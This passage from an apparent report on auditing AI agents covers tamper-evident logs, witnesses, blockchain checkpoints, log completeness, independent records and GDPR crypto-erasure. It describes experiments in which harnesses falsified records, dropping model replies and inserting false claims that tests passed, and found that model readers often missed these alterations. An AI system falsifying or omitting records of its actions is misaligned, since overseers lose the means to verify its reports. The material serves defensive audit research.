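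The auditor has to trust whoever administers the storage. Amazon's S3 service, for example, has a "governance" mode in which users with a special permission can delete locked files. The stricter "compliance" mode prevents even those users from deleting them, but the firm could still delete its whole account.

The client gains much less. The storage prevents changes to one copy, but the firm can write a second log elsewhere and present that one. To rule this out, the client would need direct access to the storage and would need to know, from November onwards, which store held the real log.

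### Signed digests and timestamps

Every evening, the firm could send the client a signed digest, a short file with the number of records, the latest hash and the date. The client then relies on its own copy. The signature lets the client prove to a court that the hash came from the firm, and it prevents the client from inventing a digest to incriminate the firm.

This fails if the client loses the digests or doesn't notice that they have stopped arriving. The firm can also send the vendor a different digest from the one it sends the client. If the two recipients compare digests, they will find the firm's signatures on two different hashes for the same seven records. That is strong evidence of equivocation, and the firm's best defense would be that someone stole its key.

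A cloud provider can also issue digests, as Amazon does with CloudTrail, which logs activity in its customers' cloud accounts. Bindschaedler and colleagues object that readers then have to trust Amazon, so the digests don't help in a dispute with Amazon. The objection is weaker when the dispute is between two of Amazon's customers.

A trusted timestamp adds a date from an outsider. In the protocol that Adams and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, specify, also known as RFC 3161, the firm would do the following:

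1. It sends h₇ and a large random number to a timestamping authority.
2. The authority returns a signed token containing the hash, the time and a serial number.
3. The firm checks that the token has the right hash and comes from the right authority. It also checks that the reply is fresh, either from the time or from the random number.

The authority never sees the log. The client has to trust that the authority keeps its key safe and its clock accurate. If it does, a token for h₇ dated 3 November proves that the firm didn't compute h₇ in December.

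But the authority doesn't compare one token with another. A firm that expects trouble can obtain tokens for both the "refused" and the "approved" versions on 3 November, and later show only the one it prefers. If it also has a token for h₃ from a few minutes earlier, it can present the first three records with that token and omit the rest. A fixed schedule makes truncation harder, because a firm that has promised a token every evening also needs one from that evening for the shortened log.

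### Public logs and witnesses

A *transparency log* is a public, append-only log whose operator regularly signs its size and Merkle root. The best-known examples belong to Certificate Transparency, which Laurie and colleagues designed to let anyone audit the companies that issue website certificates and the logs themselves. Browsers enforce it by rejecting certificates that lack receipts from enough approved logs. The firm could enter its checkpoints in such a log without publishing the records.

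Public access isn't enough if the operator can show different readers different logs. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, calls a log without protection against this "just a complicated signature algorithm". His example is a server that looks up people's encryption keys by email address, and it gets its protection from *witnesses*. A witness is a service, run by another party, that handles each new checkpoint as follows:

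1. The log sends the witness the checkpoint and a consistency proof.
2. The witness checks that the new tree contains everything in the last tree it signed for that log.
3. If so, it signs the checkpoint, adds the time and stores the checkpoint in place of the old one.

A witness stores only one checkpoint per log, so it costs very little to run, and several organisations run witnesses for free. Witnesses don't check whether the entries are true, so they would still sign a checkpoint for a log that contains a false approval.

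Readers accept a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it. If there are n witnesses and every reader requires k signatures, any two accepted checkpoints have at least 2k − n witnesses in common. An honest witness never signs two conflicting histories, so the operator needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses to get conflicting checkpoints accepted. Valsorda writes that readers are safe unless a quorum of witnesses colludes with the log, but with two of three signatures required, as in his design, the minimum is one dishonest witness, which is less than a quorum.

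In the demonstration, his organisation, Geomys, ran both the keyserver and one of the three witnesses. It could have shown a different history to each of the two outside witnesses and signed both histories itself. Someone would have had to compare what the outside witnesses had signed to notice. If the log required signatures from four of five witnesses, this attack would need three dishonest witnesses, and the log could still continue with one witness offline.

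Readers should count the independent organisations that operate witnesses, not the machines. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that custodians around the world hold 15 small devices called ArmoredWitnesses. One team, TrustFabric, operates the whole network, so a reader who distrusts TrustFabric should count all 15 devices as one witness.

Truncation needs a separate check. The first version of Valsorda's monitoring code did not check the age of a checkpoint, so the server could have hidden new entries by supplying an old checkpoint with valid signatures. About 15 more lines of code fixed this by checking the witnesses' timestamps.

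### How public logs have failed

*Upcoming CT Log Removal* (Sleevi, 2016) announced in May 2016 that Google's Chrome browser would stop relying on a log run by Izenpe, a Basque certificate authority. The log had presented two conflicting Merkle trees because Izenpe had mistakenly used the same signing key for the public log and a test log. Chrome removed it anyway, because readers can't use a log whose key has signed two histories. A firm that signs its agent's test logs with the production key could produce the same evidence against itself.

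Hardware faults can also break a log. On 30 June 2021, a monitor run by Andrew Ayer found that the first 65,569,149 entries of DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log didn't produce the root that the log had signed. Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, traced the problem to one entry, whose hash had changed by a single bit before the log signed its root. He flipped each bit of the correct hash in turn and found one of the results in the tree.

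DigiCert couldn't repair the log because it had already published the signed root, and finding a certificate to match the wrong hash would have meant breaking SHA-256. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, found no evidence that DigiCert was at fault, but Chrome retired the log. Websites kept working because each certificate already carried receipts from several logs. A firm should likewise store every checkpoint in at least two places, or one flipped bit could leave it unable to prove that it hasn't tampered with its log.

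Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, of which 16 were fatal to the log. Four of the fatal failures involved inconsistent signed trees. In six others, the log issued a receipt promising to include a certificate but didn't include it. These logs accept a certificate first and add it to the tree later, so they can lose it in between. Ayer recommends that a log send no receipt until it has signed and stored the new tree. He estimates that this change, together with simpler storage and software that detects reused keys, would have prevented 12 to 18 of the failures. He lists one security compromise but attributes none of the failures to an operator that deliberately rewrote its log. The record is therefore evidence that outsiders catch inconsistencies, but it is little evidence of how the system would fare against a determined operator.

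### Signed statements and receipts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has generalised Certificate Transparency in an architecture called SCITT, for "Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust". Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, wrote it mainly for statements about software, such as test results and release approvals. The log accepts any kind of content, so the firm could use it for the November session:

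1. The firm signs a statement that names the firm and the session and contains the checkpoint.
2. A *transparency service* checks the signature and applies its registration policy, which is itself an entry in the service's log.
3. The service adds the statement to the log.
4. It returns a *receipt*, which is a signed proof that the log includes the statement.

The client can check the receipt offline with the service's public key. The statement can contain a hash instead of sensitive text. The service must complete step 3 before step 4, which rules out the broken promises that Ayer counted.

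The client has to trust the service not to fork its log. Birkholz and colleagues forbid forks but let each service choose how to prevent them, for example with special hardware, agreement among several machines or cryptographic proofs. A receipt has to prove inclusion but need not prove consistency with earlier trees. A client with one receipt therefore can't tell whether the vendor sees the same log, and an auditor has to read the log to find out. The firm can depend less on one service by registering the same statement with several.

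The firm can still choose which statements to register, so Birkholz and colleagues advise readers to reject any statement without a receipt from a service they trust. Statements may be registered in a different order from the one in which the firm signed them. If someone steals the service's key, the service may roll its log back to a point before the theft, which also removes honest statements registered after that point. The firm and the client should both keep copies of the statements so that they can register them again.

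The architecture became RFC 9943 in June 2026. It is a Proposed Standard, the first of two levels on the IETF's standards track. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, defines the receipt format, which has the same status. In August, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page still listed the standard interface for submitting statements as awaiting publication. Firms can therefore build on the formats now, but may have to adjust the software that connects to a service. Microsoft already documents a transparency service with signed receipts and registration policies.

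### A checkpoint on a public blockchain

A public blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers copy and extend under shared rules, so no single organisation can easily rewrite it. After each batch of events, the Flight Recorder sends the blockchain a 32-byte root and a link to the previous root. A small program on the blockchain, called a *contract*, stores both with the sender's address, the batch number and the time. The firm keeps the records themselves.

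Blockchains charge for computation in units called *gas*. Bindschaedler and colleagues published 100 checkpoints on a test network and measured an average of 91,800 gas each. They assumed a price per unit of 30 gwei (billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency) on Ethereum and 0.01 gwei on a secondary chain, which bundles transactions and settles them on Ethereum. With ether at $2,500, a checkpoint costs about $6.89 on Ethereum and less than a quarter of a cent on the secondary chain. The table gives their totals for 100,000 events, or about 28 hours of work at one event per second.

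| Events per checkpoint | Time between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Cost on secondary chain | Cost on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10,000 | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | 1,000 | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | 100 | $0.23 | $689 |

The gas figures are measured, but the 3,000-fold difference between the last two columns is the ratio of the two assumed prices. The calculation also leaves out the fee that secondary chains such as Base, whose test network the study used, charge for posting data to Ethereum. The dollar figures will change with the market, but they show that at prices close to these, Ethereum itself is too expensive for frequent checkpoints, while a secondary chain costs little compared with running the agent.

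The 100-second window applies only to an agent that never pauses. The November session produced seven records, so a recorder that waits for 100 records might leave the email without a checkpoint for hours. The recorder can avoid this by closing each batch after a fixed time, even if it isn't full. The firm could also delay publication on purpose, so someone has to watch for late checkpoints.

Readers must trust that the chain will keep running and that its history is final. Many secondary chains depend on one *sequencer*, a computer that puts transactions in order. If it fails or rejects the firm's transactions, the firm can submit them through Ethereum instead, but the window grows in the meantime.

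### Whether strangers need a blockchain

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare a public chain to signed digests, transparency logs and timestamps, and conclude that only the chain works for parties who haven't agreed on an intermediary in advance. They acknowledge that the parties still have to know which contract and which sender's address count, and suggest that each operator publish these separately, for example in a signed document. If the operator publishes two roots for the same batch from that address, the first counts and the second is evidence of misconduct.

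Without that document, the firm could publish the "refused" history from one address and the "approved" history from another, and both would look orderly. In December it could tell the client that the second address had always been the official one. The client therefore needs to know the right address before the dispute, which is a kind of prior agreement, though a smaller one than choosing an intermediary.

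The chain also holds only the root, so the client needs the record and its proof to find out whether anyone approved the email. The firm may have lost them or may refuse to hand them over. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that storage and disclosure need a separate arrangement.

The experiment tested no alternative remedies, so it can't show whether neutral verification requires the full system. Only the full system allowed such verification, but it was also the only version that published anything outside the firm. A version with timestamps or a witnessed log might have done as well.

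Agreement in advance may also matter less than they suggest. In December, a court could accept a token from a reputable timestamping authority that the client had never heard of in November. It could also doubt a little-known blockchain. The advantage of a large public chain is that neither side can easily accuse a particular company of favouring the other. This matters most when the parties are in different countries and share no regulator or trusted service.

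### The email as a dispute between two firms

Suppose the client is a company and the file went to its competitor. The firm produces a log that lists the email as approved by the employee, but the client suspects the record originally read "refused".

The firm's own auditors may want to know whether an engineer changed the record after the complaint. A hash chain on write-once storage is enough for them, as long as the engineers who run the agent can't administer the storage. Publishing checkpoints would add little, because the auditors already have access to the storage.

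A named regulator can receive signed digests directly. If its digest from 3 November matches the version of the log that says "approved", the firm didn't rewrite the record in December, and the digest protects an honest firm from the client's accusation. If it doesn't match, the firm has to explain why. Digests work better than timestamps alone because the regulator will notice a missing digest and the firm can't keep a second version of the log in reserve. The client could use its contract to require the same digests from the firm and compare them with the regulator's. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves say that a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain when the parties have agreed on an auditor.

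Strangers are harder to satisfy because they received no digests. A person whose salary was in the file, but who had no dealings with the firm in November, needs a checkpoint that was already public, under an identity the firm had already announced. A transparency log with independent witnesses is the better choice, since the witnesses check every new checkpoint against the last. A public chain makes sense if the two sides can't find witnesses they both accept. With either one, somebody still has to keep the records and be willing to show them.

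None of these remedies works retroactively. If the firm first publishes a checkpoint on 2 December, it fixes whatever the log says by then.

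## Whether everything that happened was recorded

A checkpoint from 3 November can show whether the records in the firm's log that day have since been changed. If the harness never recorded the email, the checkpoint covers a log without that record, and every later check passes. *Integrity* means that records have not changed since the software wrote them. *Completeness* means that the log has a record of every event of the relevant kind. Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints protect only integrity. Bindschaedler and colleagues state explicitly that completeness is not a goal of their Flight Recorder, which protects the events that reach it but cannot ensure that every event reaches it.

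### Three emails in the log, four at the gateway

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* includes a teaching case about an agent's March emails. In the final state, E, the agent's log has valid signatures and an intact hash chain. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway delivered four from the agent's account.

The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route its software doesn't log, the software may have dropped the record, or a person may have sent the email from the same account. The authorization server has no grant for this email, so if the agent sent it, it broke policy P-7. If a person sent it, the claim doesn't apply, because it covers only the agent's emails. The verdict on this email is therefore undecidable until another record shows who sent it, such as a gateway record of which program connected. The firm could have avoided the problem by giving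 the agent a mail account that nobody else could use.

Financial auditors test for false and missing entries, which they call testing for *occurrence* and *completeness*. To test occurrence, the auditor checks each email in the agent's log against the gateway's list, which exposes entries for emails that nobody sent. To test completeness, the auditor checks each email on the gateway's list against the agent's log. Only the completeness test finds the fourth email, because that email is missing from the agent's log.

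### Why a log cannot prove its own completeness

According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, no reliable rule can confirm the claim about March from the agent's log alone. The proof uses a simple model:

1. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log. It may leave out an action, but it never records one that it didn't take.
2. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it.
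3. The audited party can't alter or forge the independent writer's records.
4. The auditor's rule is *sound*, which means that it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

Suppose the agent's log lists three emails, each with a valid grant. If the agent sent only those three, the claim that every email it sent had a valid grant is true. If it also sent a fourth without a grant, and its software didn't record it, the claim is false. The log is the same in both cases, so the verdict must be the same too, as in the proof about clicks and grants. "Supported" would be wrong if there was a fourth email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

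The auditor can't use signatures or checkpoints to tell the two histories apart, because the firm signs the same three entries in both. The authorization server's log doesn't help either, although another team writes it, because it doesn't record an email sent without a grant. To support the claim, the auditor needs an independent record in which the missing email would have appeared. The gateway's log is such a record if every external email has to pass through the gateway.

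### How far the premises hold

A bug or a dishonest operator can produce false entries, so the premise that the audited party never invents actions is too generous. Without that premise, even more histories fit the same entries, so the agent's log still can't show that everything was recorded. Some contradictions also become less certain. In state C, the agent's own entry is what links the agent to the email without a grant, and a bug could have written that entry.

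Soundness is a strict requirement, because a sound rule can never be wrong. Financial auditors accept a small risk of error and often check only a sample, an approach the paper doesn't consider. Suppose an auditor picks 300 emails at random from the gateway's log and finds all of them in the agent's log. If the agent's log were missing 1% of emails, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), so the auditor can be fairly confident that less than 1% are missing. The auditor has to draw the sample from the gateway's log, because a sample from the agent's log can't contain an email that the agent's software left out. So even a weaker, statistical claim needs a second record.

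The independent writer may not be accurate. In state D, the authorization server lost an hour of its log in a storage migration, and a gateway could lose records the same way. A gateway also records only what passes through it, so it can record that a file with a certain hash went to a certain address, but not whether the figures in the file were correct.

If a gateway misses some emails, its log can't support a claim about all of them. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) compared the records of agent controls with those of the operating system. They concluded that a gateway can inspect the full content of an action, but only if the action passes through it, while monitoring in the operating system's kernel covers nearly every action but not its content. A firm that relies on a gateway therefore has to block the other routes and test that they stay blocked.

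Whether a writer is independent also depends on who is asking. The firm's internal auditors can treat the IT department's gateway as independent of the team that runs the agent. The client in the November case can't, because the firm controls both. The client would need a record from outside the firm, such as one from the recipient's mail server.

### Records that honest software loses

Logs can lose records by accident. In an example from Shaw, a service allows an agent to refund $450, the agent issues the refund, and the database holding the record then crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes. After the restart, the hash chain is one record shorter, but it still verifies.

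Shaw reproduced this failure by setting a database to confirm each write before the data had reached the disk. In five runs that each included a crash, the database lost seven decisions that the service had already sent to its clients, at least one in each run. Every hash chain still passed verification, and Shaw detected the losses only because the clients had kept their own list of the answers they received.

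The remedy is to store the record safely before answering. The service did this in the 70 test runs described earlier, which covered 155,946 requests, and no decision that a client received was missing from the log. This slows the service, because each customer's records have to join a single chain one at a time. On a laptop, the service could handle a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer while answering 99% of requests within half a second. If each agent makes one tool call every five seconds, that is enough for nearly 300 agents.

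The firm also has to decide what happens when the service can't write a record. A *fail-closed* system blocks the tool call. A *fail-open* system lets the call run, and in this product the client software then stores a *gap marker*, which notes that a call ran without a decision. This lets the auditor see that something is missing. The product fails open by default, so a firm that wants it to fail closed has to choose that setting. Some other systems drop records. According to Shaw, the policy engine Open Policy Agent keeps its decision logs in memory before uploading them and discards the oldest entries when the buffer is full.

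These results assume that the operator is honest and that every tool call goes through the service.

### What harnesses leave out

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider can check the records that harnesses write. They first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, most of them for coding, and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three keep an append-only log, but the framework writes it, and one of the three adds a checksum that it also computes itself. The other thirteen keep no such log.

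Language models did this reading. Claude Sonnet 5 had to cite a file and line for every verdict, and DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed with its verdicts on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks. Human reviewers checked a sample of the audit's other findings but not this one. The audit excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code, so it doesn't show what those products record.

The researchers then added a hash chain to the records of aider, a coding tool, and made the tool falsify them as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a statement, which the model never made, that all the tests had passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, as expected from the argument above, because the tool computed the hashes from whatever it wrote.

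SWE-agent, an unmodified harness, also left tool calls out of its records. It accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sends several at once, or includes an argument that the harness doesn't support, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5, the records of 19 out of 28 runs lacked tool calls that the model had made. In total, 37 of 412 calls (9%) were missing.

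SWE-agent rejected nearly all of these calls, so the gaps mostly concern attempts rather than completed actions. Attempts can still matter in an audit. The client would want to know if the document agent had first asked to send the file to a different address and the harness had rejected the request. Such gaps were uncommon outside SWE-agent. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from the study's five harnesses would mislead a reader, and nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent.

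### Whether a careful reader notices

An experienced reader might spot a gap or a false entry because it doesn't fit the rest of the record. To test this, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) on fourteen coding tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from real production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software bugs. Each harness attempted each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, which gave 140 runs of at most seven minutes each.

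Three language models then read the harness records, together with the failing test's output and the final changes to the code. They correctly named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 3% to 17% when they saw only the final code. Five people each read one record per task, and their majority answer was right for 11 of the 14.

The readers did much worse at noticing changes to the records. The researchers made 115 altered copies, each with one item removed, rewritten or added. They refined the alterations until Claude Sonnet 5 could no longer reliably pick the altered copy when shown it beside the original. In the main test, each reader saw one copy at a time.

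| Reader | Names the fault | Flags altered records | Flags clean records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

Dai and colleagues consider Claude Sonnet 5 the best of these readers, although Gemini flagged many more of the altered records. Gemini also flagged two in five clean ones, and for both models the share of altered records flagged was about 43 percentage points higher than the share of clean ones. Which model is more useful depends on how much a false alarm matters. If ten of an auditor's 1,000 records had alterations like these, most of the records either model flagged would be clean. Claude would flag about five of the ten and about 50 clean records, while Gemini would flag eight or nine of the ten and more than 400 clean records.

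Omissions were especially hard to detect. The researchers showed Claude and DeepSeek the aider records from the falsified runs, along with honest ones, and asked directly whether each record was faithful. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful and 11 of 14 honest ones, so it suspected the honest records more often. Both were better at spotting the invented statement about the tests, which Claude flagged in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11. But when the researchers asked Claude only what had happened in those runs, it cited the invented statement as the agent's own report every time.

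The models also overstated how well the log supported their answers. Each had to quote the passages behind its answers and mark whether anything other than the agent's own words supported them. Claude marked 87% of its quotations as having such support, but a mechanical check found it for only 69%. The gaps were larger for DeepSeek (94% against 48%) and Gemini (96% against 41%). An auditor who uses a model to read logs should therefore not rely on the model's own assessment of how well the log supports its conclusions.

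### Comparing two accounts of the same run

Dai and colleagues also kept an independent record of each run. A *proxy*, a program that relays traffic, logged everything that passed between the harness and the model. Other software logged every process that started and every file that changed. An ordinary program then compared this record with the harness's own:

- An item that appears only in the independent record is an omission by the harness.
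- An item that appears only in the harness's record is an invention or a rewrite.

This comparison caught all 28 of the falsified aider runs that had passed the hash-chain check.

The most convincing test used 84 new runs of three harnesses with GPT-5.5. The researchers fixed the comparison rules before the first run. The program found 64 of 66 alterations and reported no false entries in the 84 clean records. It did report omissions in 15 of them, but these were tool calls that SWE-agent had actually left out. When the researchers later ran the other two harnesses under the same rules, the program found 52 of 56 alterations and again reported no false entries in the clean records.

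An earlier test covered 115 altered records from all five harnesses, produced with DeepSeek as the model. The program found 109 of the alterations, but its false-alarm rate is uncertain because the researchers wrote some of the rules' exemptions after reading these records. The exemptions cover text that legitimately appears only in the harness's record, such as the output of the last tool call, which never goes back to the model. The program flagged 37 of the 115 clean records with only the exemptions named in advance, and one with all of them. The evidence for a low false-alarm rate therefore comes mainly from the later runs, for which the researchers set the rules beforehand.

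A harness can also give the model and the auditor the same false information. In 14 further runs, the researchers made a harness replace the output of any failing test with a passing result before it reached the model or the record, so the log of model traffic also contained the false result. But a failing test program also returns an exit code that signals failure, and the operating system had recorded that code. The exit codes revealed the replacement in all 11 runs where there was a failed test to hide, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

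In an adversarial test, a model that knew the comparison rules found one weakness in them, and a small correction fixed it.

Giving the independent record to a language model was much less useful than comparing the two records with a program. In the original 140 runs, the rate at which the models named the fault changed by two percentage points or less when they were given the independent record. The experiment didn't test whether the models would have found more alterations if they had been given both records.

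The approach adds little overhead. The proxy added about 1.2 milliseconds to a typical model call, and the independent record needs slightly more space than the harness's own. The tested version took 2.78 times as much space because it kept a new copy each time either of two harnesses rewrote its whole file. But the tasks were short and all involved code, so the results may not carry over to an agent that works for days across many services. The method can't detect a change to the text of the last tool output, because the independent record has only an exit code for it. It also assumes that whoever runs the independent recorder is honest, which matters most in a dispute with the firm.

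### Where to keep an independent record

An agent's action leaves traces in several places, and each one can supply an independent record.

| Place | What it can record | What it can miss | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The full content of each call that passes through it | Actions by other routes | The firm |
| Operating system | Nearly every process, file change and connection | The content and purpose of actions | Whoever administers the machine |
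| Receiving service | What arrived and what the service did with it | Failed attempts; actions at other services | Another company or team |
| Model provider | What the model received and what it asked for | Whether the harness did it; calls to other models | The provider |
| Attested hardware | Proof of which program was running | Actions by other programs | The firm, but the chip maker certifies the keys |

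A gateway is the easiest place to record both an action and the decision to allow it. Aegis, the call-intercepting tool from Nian and colleagues, writes signed and hash-chained records and works with 14 agent frameworks. In a test of 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. At the median delay, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would lose about eight seconds, so speed is not a good reason to do without a gateway.

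Nian and colleagues acknowledge that such a tool can observe only what happens within its boundary. One way to enforce the boundary is to give an email account's password to the gateway instead of the agent. The agent then can't send email from that account except through the gateway, even if its software has a bug or an attacker takes control of it.

Monitoring in the operating system is harder to avoid, but it may record only that the mail program opened a connection and sent some data. The auditor has to match that event with a more detailed log to find out which file went to whom. Such monitoring works best as a check on other records, like the exit codes in the experiment above.

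The receiving service is often the best source of evidence for an outsider because it doesn't belong to the party being audited. A bank has records of the payments it made, and the recipient's mail server has records of the messages it accepted. These records can also be used to measure how complete the agent's log is, which can't be done from the log alone. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for enforcing signed permissions on agents, defines audit completeness as the share of calls observed at the receiving end that have a matching log record. In state E, this share is three out of four, assuming that the agent sent all four emails. The proposal sets a target of 100% but reports no results yet.

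An auditor has to know whom to ask for records, though. If the agent sent the November file to an address the auditor doesn't suspect, the auditor won't ask that recipient. A recipient who is asked may refuse, or may have deleted the message. The log kept by the firm's email service is more useful, because it covers every recipient. If an outside company runs that service, the client has a record that the firm can't easily change.

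The model provider has a copy of what the model received and wrote. In the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and every copy matched the independent record exactly. This is good evidence that nobody had edited that part of the record. For the two harnesses they added later, which receive replies piece by piece, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. Providers may also delete their copies after a while, and a firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no outside provider. Even a full set of copies would show only that the model asked to send the November email, not that the harness sent it or that anyone approved it.

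For the November email, it would be sensible for the firm to give the agent a separate mail account and compare the agent's log with the mail service's delivery log every day. A program can match the two by recipient, attachment hash and a shared identifier, and report anything that appears in only one log. Daily checks also make the firm more likely to find a missing record while other evidence still exists.

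### What attestation adds

*Attestation* is a way for a computer to prove to someone else which software it is running. Some server processors can do this for a protected area of memory that the rest of the machine can't read. If the document agent's harness ran in such an area, an auditor could check it as follows:

1. The processor hashes the harness's code as it loads. This hash is called a *measurement*.
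2. The auditor's software sends a random number, so that the firm can't reuse an old answer.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the random number with a key that the chip maker has certified.
4. The auditor's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of a version of the harness that independent experts have reviewed.

If everything matches, the auditor knows that the reviewed code was running, which can help show that the log is complete. Suppose the reviewed harness always writes a record before it sends an email, and the mail service accepts messages from the agent's account only if they come from that harness. A fourth email could not then go out without a record, which rules out the second of the two histories in the argument above. The agent's log can support the claim after all, because the firm no longer controls what the logging software does.

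The auditor has to trust several other parties instead. The chip maker must have designed its processors well and must certify only genuine ones. Researchers have extracted signing keys from some server processors by attaching equipment to the machine, and a firm that owns its servers could try the same. The experts must also have understood the code. The unmodified SWE-agent program left out the tool calls, and attestation would only have confirmed that the runs used that program.

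The firm still controls the disk and the network, so it could delete records after the harness writes them. The harness therefore has to send each record, or at least a checkpoint, to another party before sending the email. The firm could also run a second agent outside the protected area, with a different mail account.

Some systems apply the same idea with software instead of special hardware. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes one for agents on large computing clusters. A probe in each machine's operating system gathers evidence of what the agents do, and a separate verifier checks this evidence against the rules and keeps its own tamper-evident log. An agent can't edit that log, but someone who controls a machine's operating system may be able to feed the verifier false evidence. The system is therefore more useful to a cluster operator who distrusts the agents than to an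 outsider who distrusts the operator.

Every independent record is another copy of information about the people involved. A full copy of the gateway's traffic would include the client's figures, but the auditor needs only the sender, the recipient, the time and the attachment's hash. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* therefore recommends that a second record keep only the fields needed for the verdict, with limits on who can read it and for how long.

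## Erasure and confidentiality in a log that must not change

Suppose the client in the November case is Clara Weiss, a self-employed architect. Most of the session's seven records contain information about her. The agent searched for her name (e₁), read a file with her income and phone number (e₂) and emailed that file to an outsider (e₅). In February she asks the firm to erase her data.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives her a right to erasure. Even if she doesn't ask, the firm must erase personal data once it no longer needs the data and any legal retention period has ended. There are exceptions, such as for data needed for a legal claim, so the firm may be able to keep the records while she disputes the email, but not indefinitely.

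However, deleting e₂ or blanking out Weiss's name in it would break the hash chain. If the firm recomputed the later hashes, they wouldn't match the checkpoints that others hold, and those others couldn't tell a lawful erasure from a cover-up. The checkpoints would also stop protecting other customers' records in the same log.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the data protection authorities of the EU countries, has addressed the same conflict in blockchains. In the current version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), adopted in July, it says that technical impossibility doesn't excuse breaking the GDPR. It also warns that an operator who didn't plan for deletion may have to delete the whole chain. Parts of the guidelines don't cover a chain that one organisation creates and controls for itself,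 the kind most like the firm's log. But the GDPR still applies to such a log, and the EDPB suggests its protective measures could be useful there too.

### Keeping the content outside the chain

The main remedy is to keep personal data out of the chain from the start. Bindschaedler and colleagues divide each event into a *payload*, which holds the full content, and a small record. The record contains a sequence number, the payload's hash, the previous record's hash and some plain-text metadata, such as the tool's name and the time. Only these small records go into the hash chain and the Merkle trees. For the file that the agent read, the method works as follows:

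1. The harness encrypts the payload m₂ with a key k₂ and puts the result, the *ciphertext*, in a separate store.
2. It computes the payload's hash, d₂ = H(m₂), and writes d₂ into the record e₂.
3. It adds e₂ to the hash chain.
4. If an auditor needs the content, the firm supplies the ciphertext and k₂. The auditor decrypts the payload, hashes it and compares the result with d₂.
5. When erasure is due, the firm destroys every copy of k₂ and adds a new record that notes the erasure.

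After step 5, nobody can read the ciphertext. The record e₂ still contains d₂, so the chain passes every check. Engineers call this *crypto-erasure*.

The firm should delete the ciphertext as well if it can, but copies may survive in backups or in write-once storage. Destroying one 32-byte key makes all those copies unreadable. This works only if the firm knows where every copy of the key is. It has to back up its keys, because a disk failure could otherwise destroy evidence, so it must destroy the key's backups too. Crypto-erasure has no effect on unencrypted copies, such as those in a monitoring tool or the outsider's mailbox.

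In step 2, the harness hashes the readable payload instead of the ciphertext. With some common encryption methods, including AES-GCM, a dishonest firm can construct a ciphertext that decrypts to different messages under two different keys. If the record contained only the ciphertext's hash, the firm could give Weiss a key that produces "approved" and the agent's vendor a key that produces "refused".

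Anything the record stores as plain text survives the erasure. A tool name and a timestamp are mostly harmless, but a file path such as `/clients/weiss-clara/income.xlsx` identifies Clara Weiss. The approver's name is also personal data, and that employee has the same right to erasure.

### How aiAuthZ redacts old records

The aiAuthZ gateway, which authorises agents' tool calls, uses a version of this design. According to Kodathala, it encrypts messages, tool arguments and results in its database. The hash of each row in its audit log covers the decision and a hash of the content, but not the ciphertext. When rows are older than the firm's retention period, the gateway does three things:

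1. It clears their encrypted content.
2. It marks the rows as redacted but keeps them.
3. It adds an entry about the redaction to the end of the chain.

Suppose the email is row 5 and the log has 9,000 rows when the redaction runs. The redaction removes the email's recipient and text from row 5. It leaves the sequence number, the hash of the content, the decision "allowed" and the row's own hash, so the chain still verifies from the first row to the last. Row 9,001 records the redaction. Row 5 is also marked as redacted, but its hash can't cover that mark, since adding it would have changed the hash. An auditor therefore needs row 9,001 to tell a recorded redaction from a column that someone quietly emptied.

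Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure, although the gateway doesn't destroy a key. A single master key protects all the encrypted columns, including the users' signing keys, so destroying it would erase everyone's data and stop the gateway from working. Kodathala writes that the payloads become unrecoverable, but anyone with the master key could still read them in a database backup from before the redaction, so the firm has to delete those backups too.

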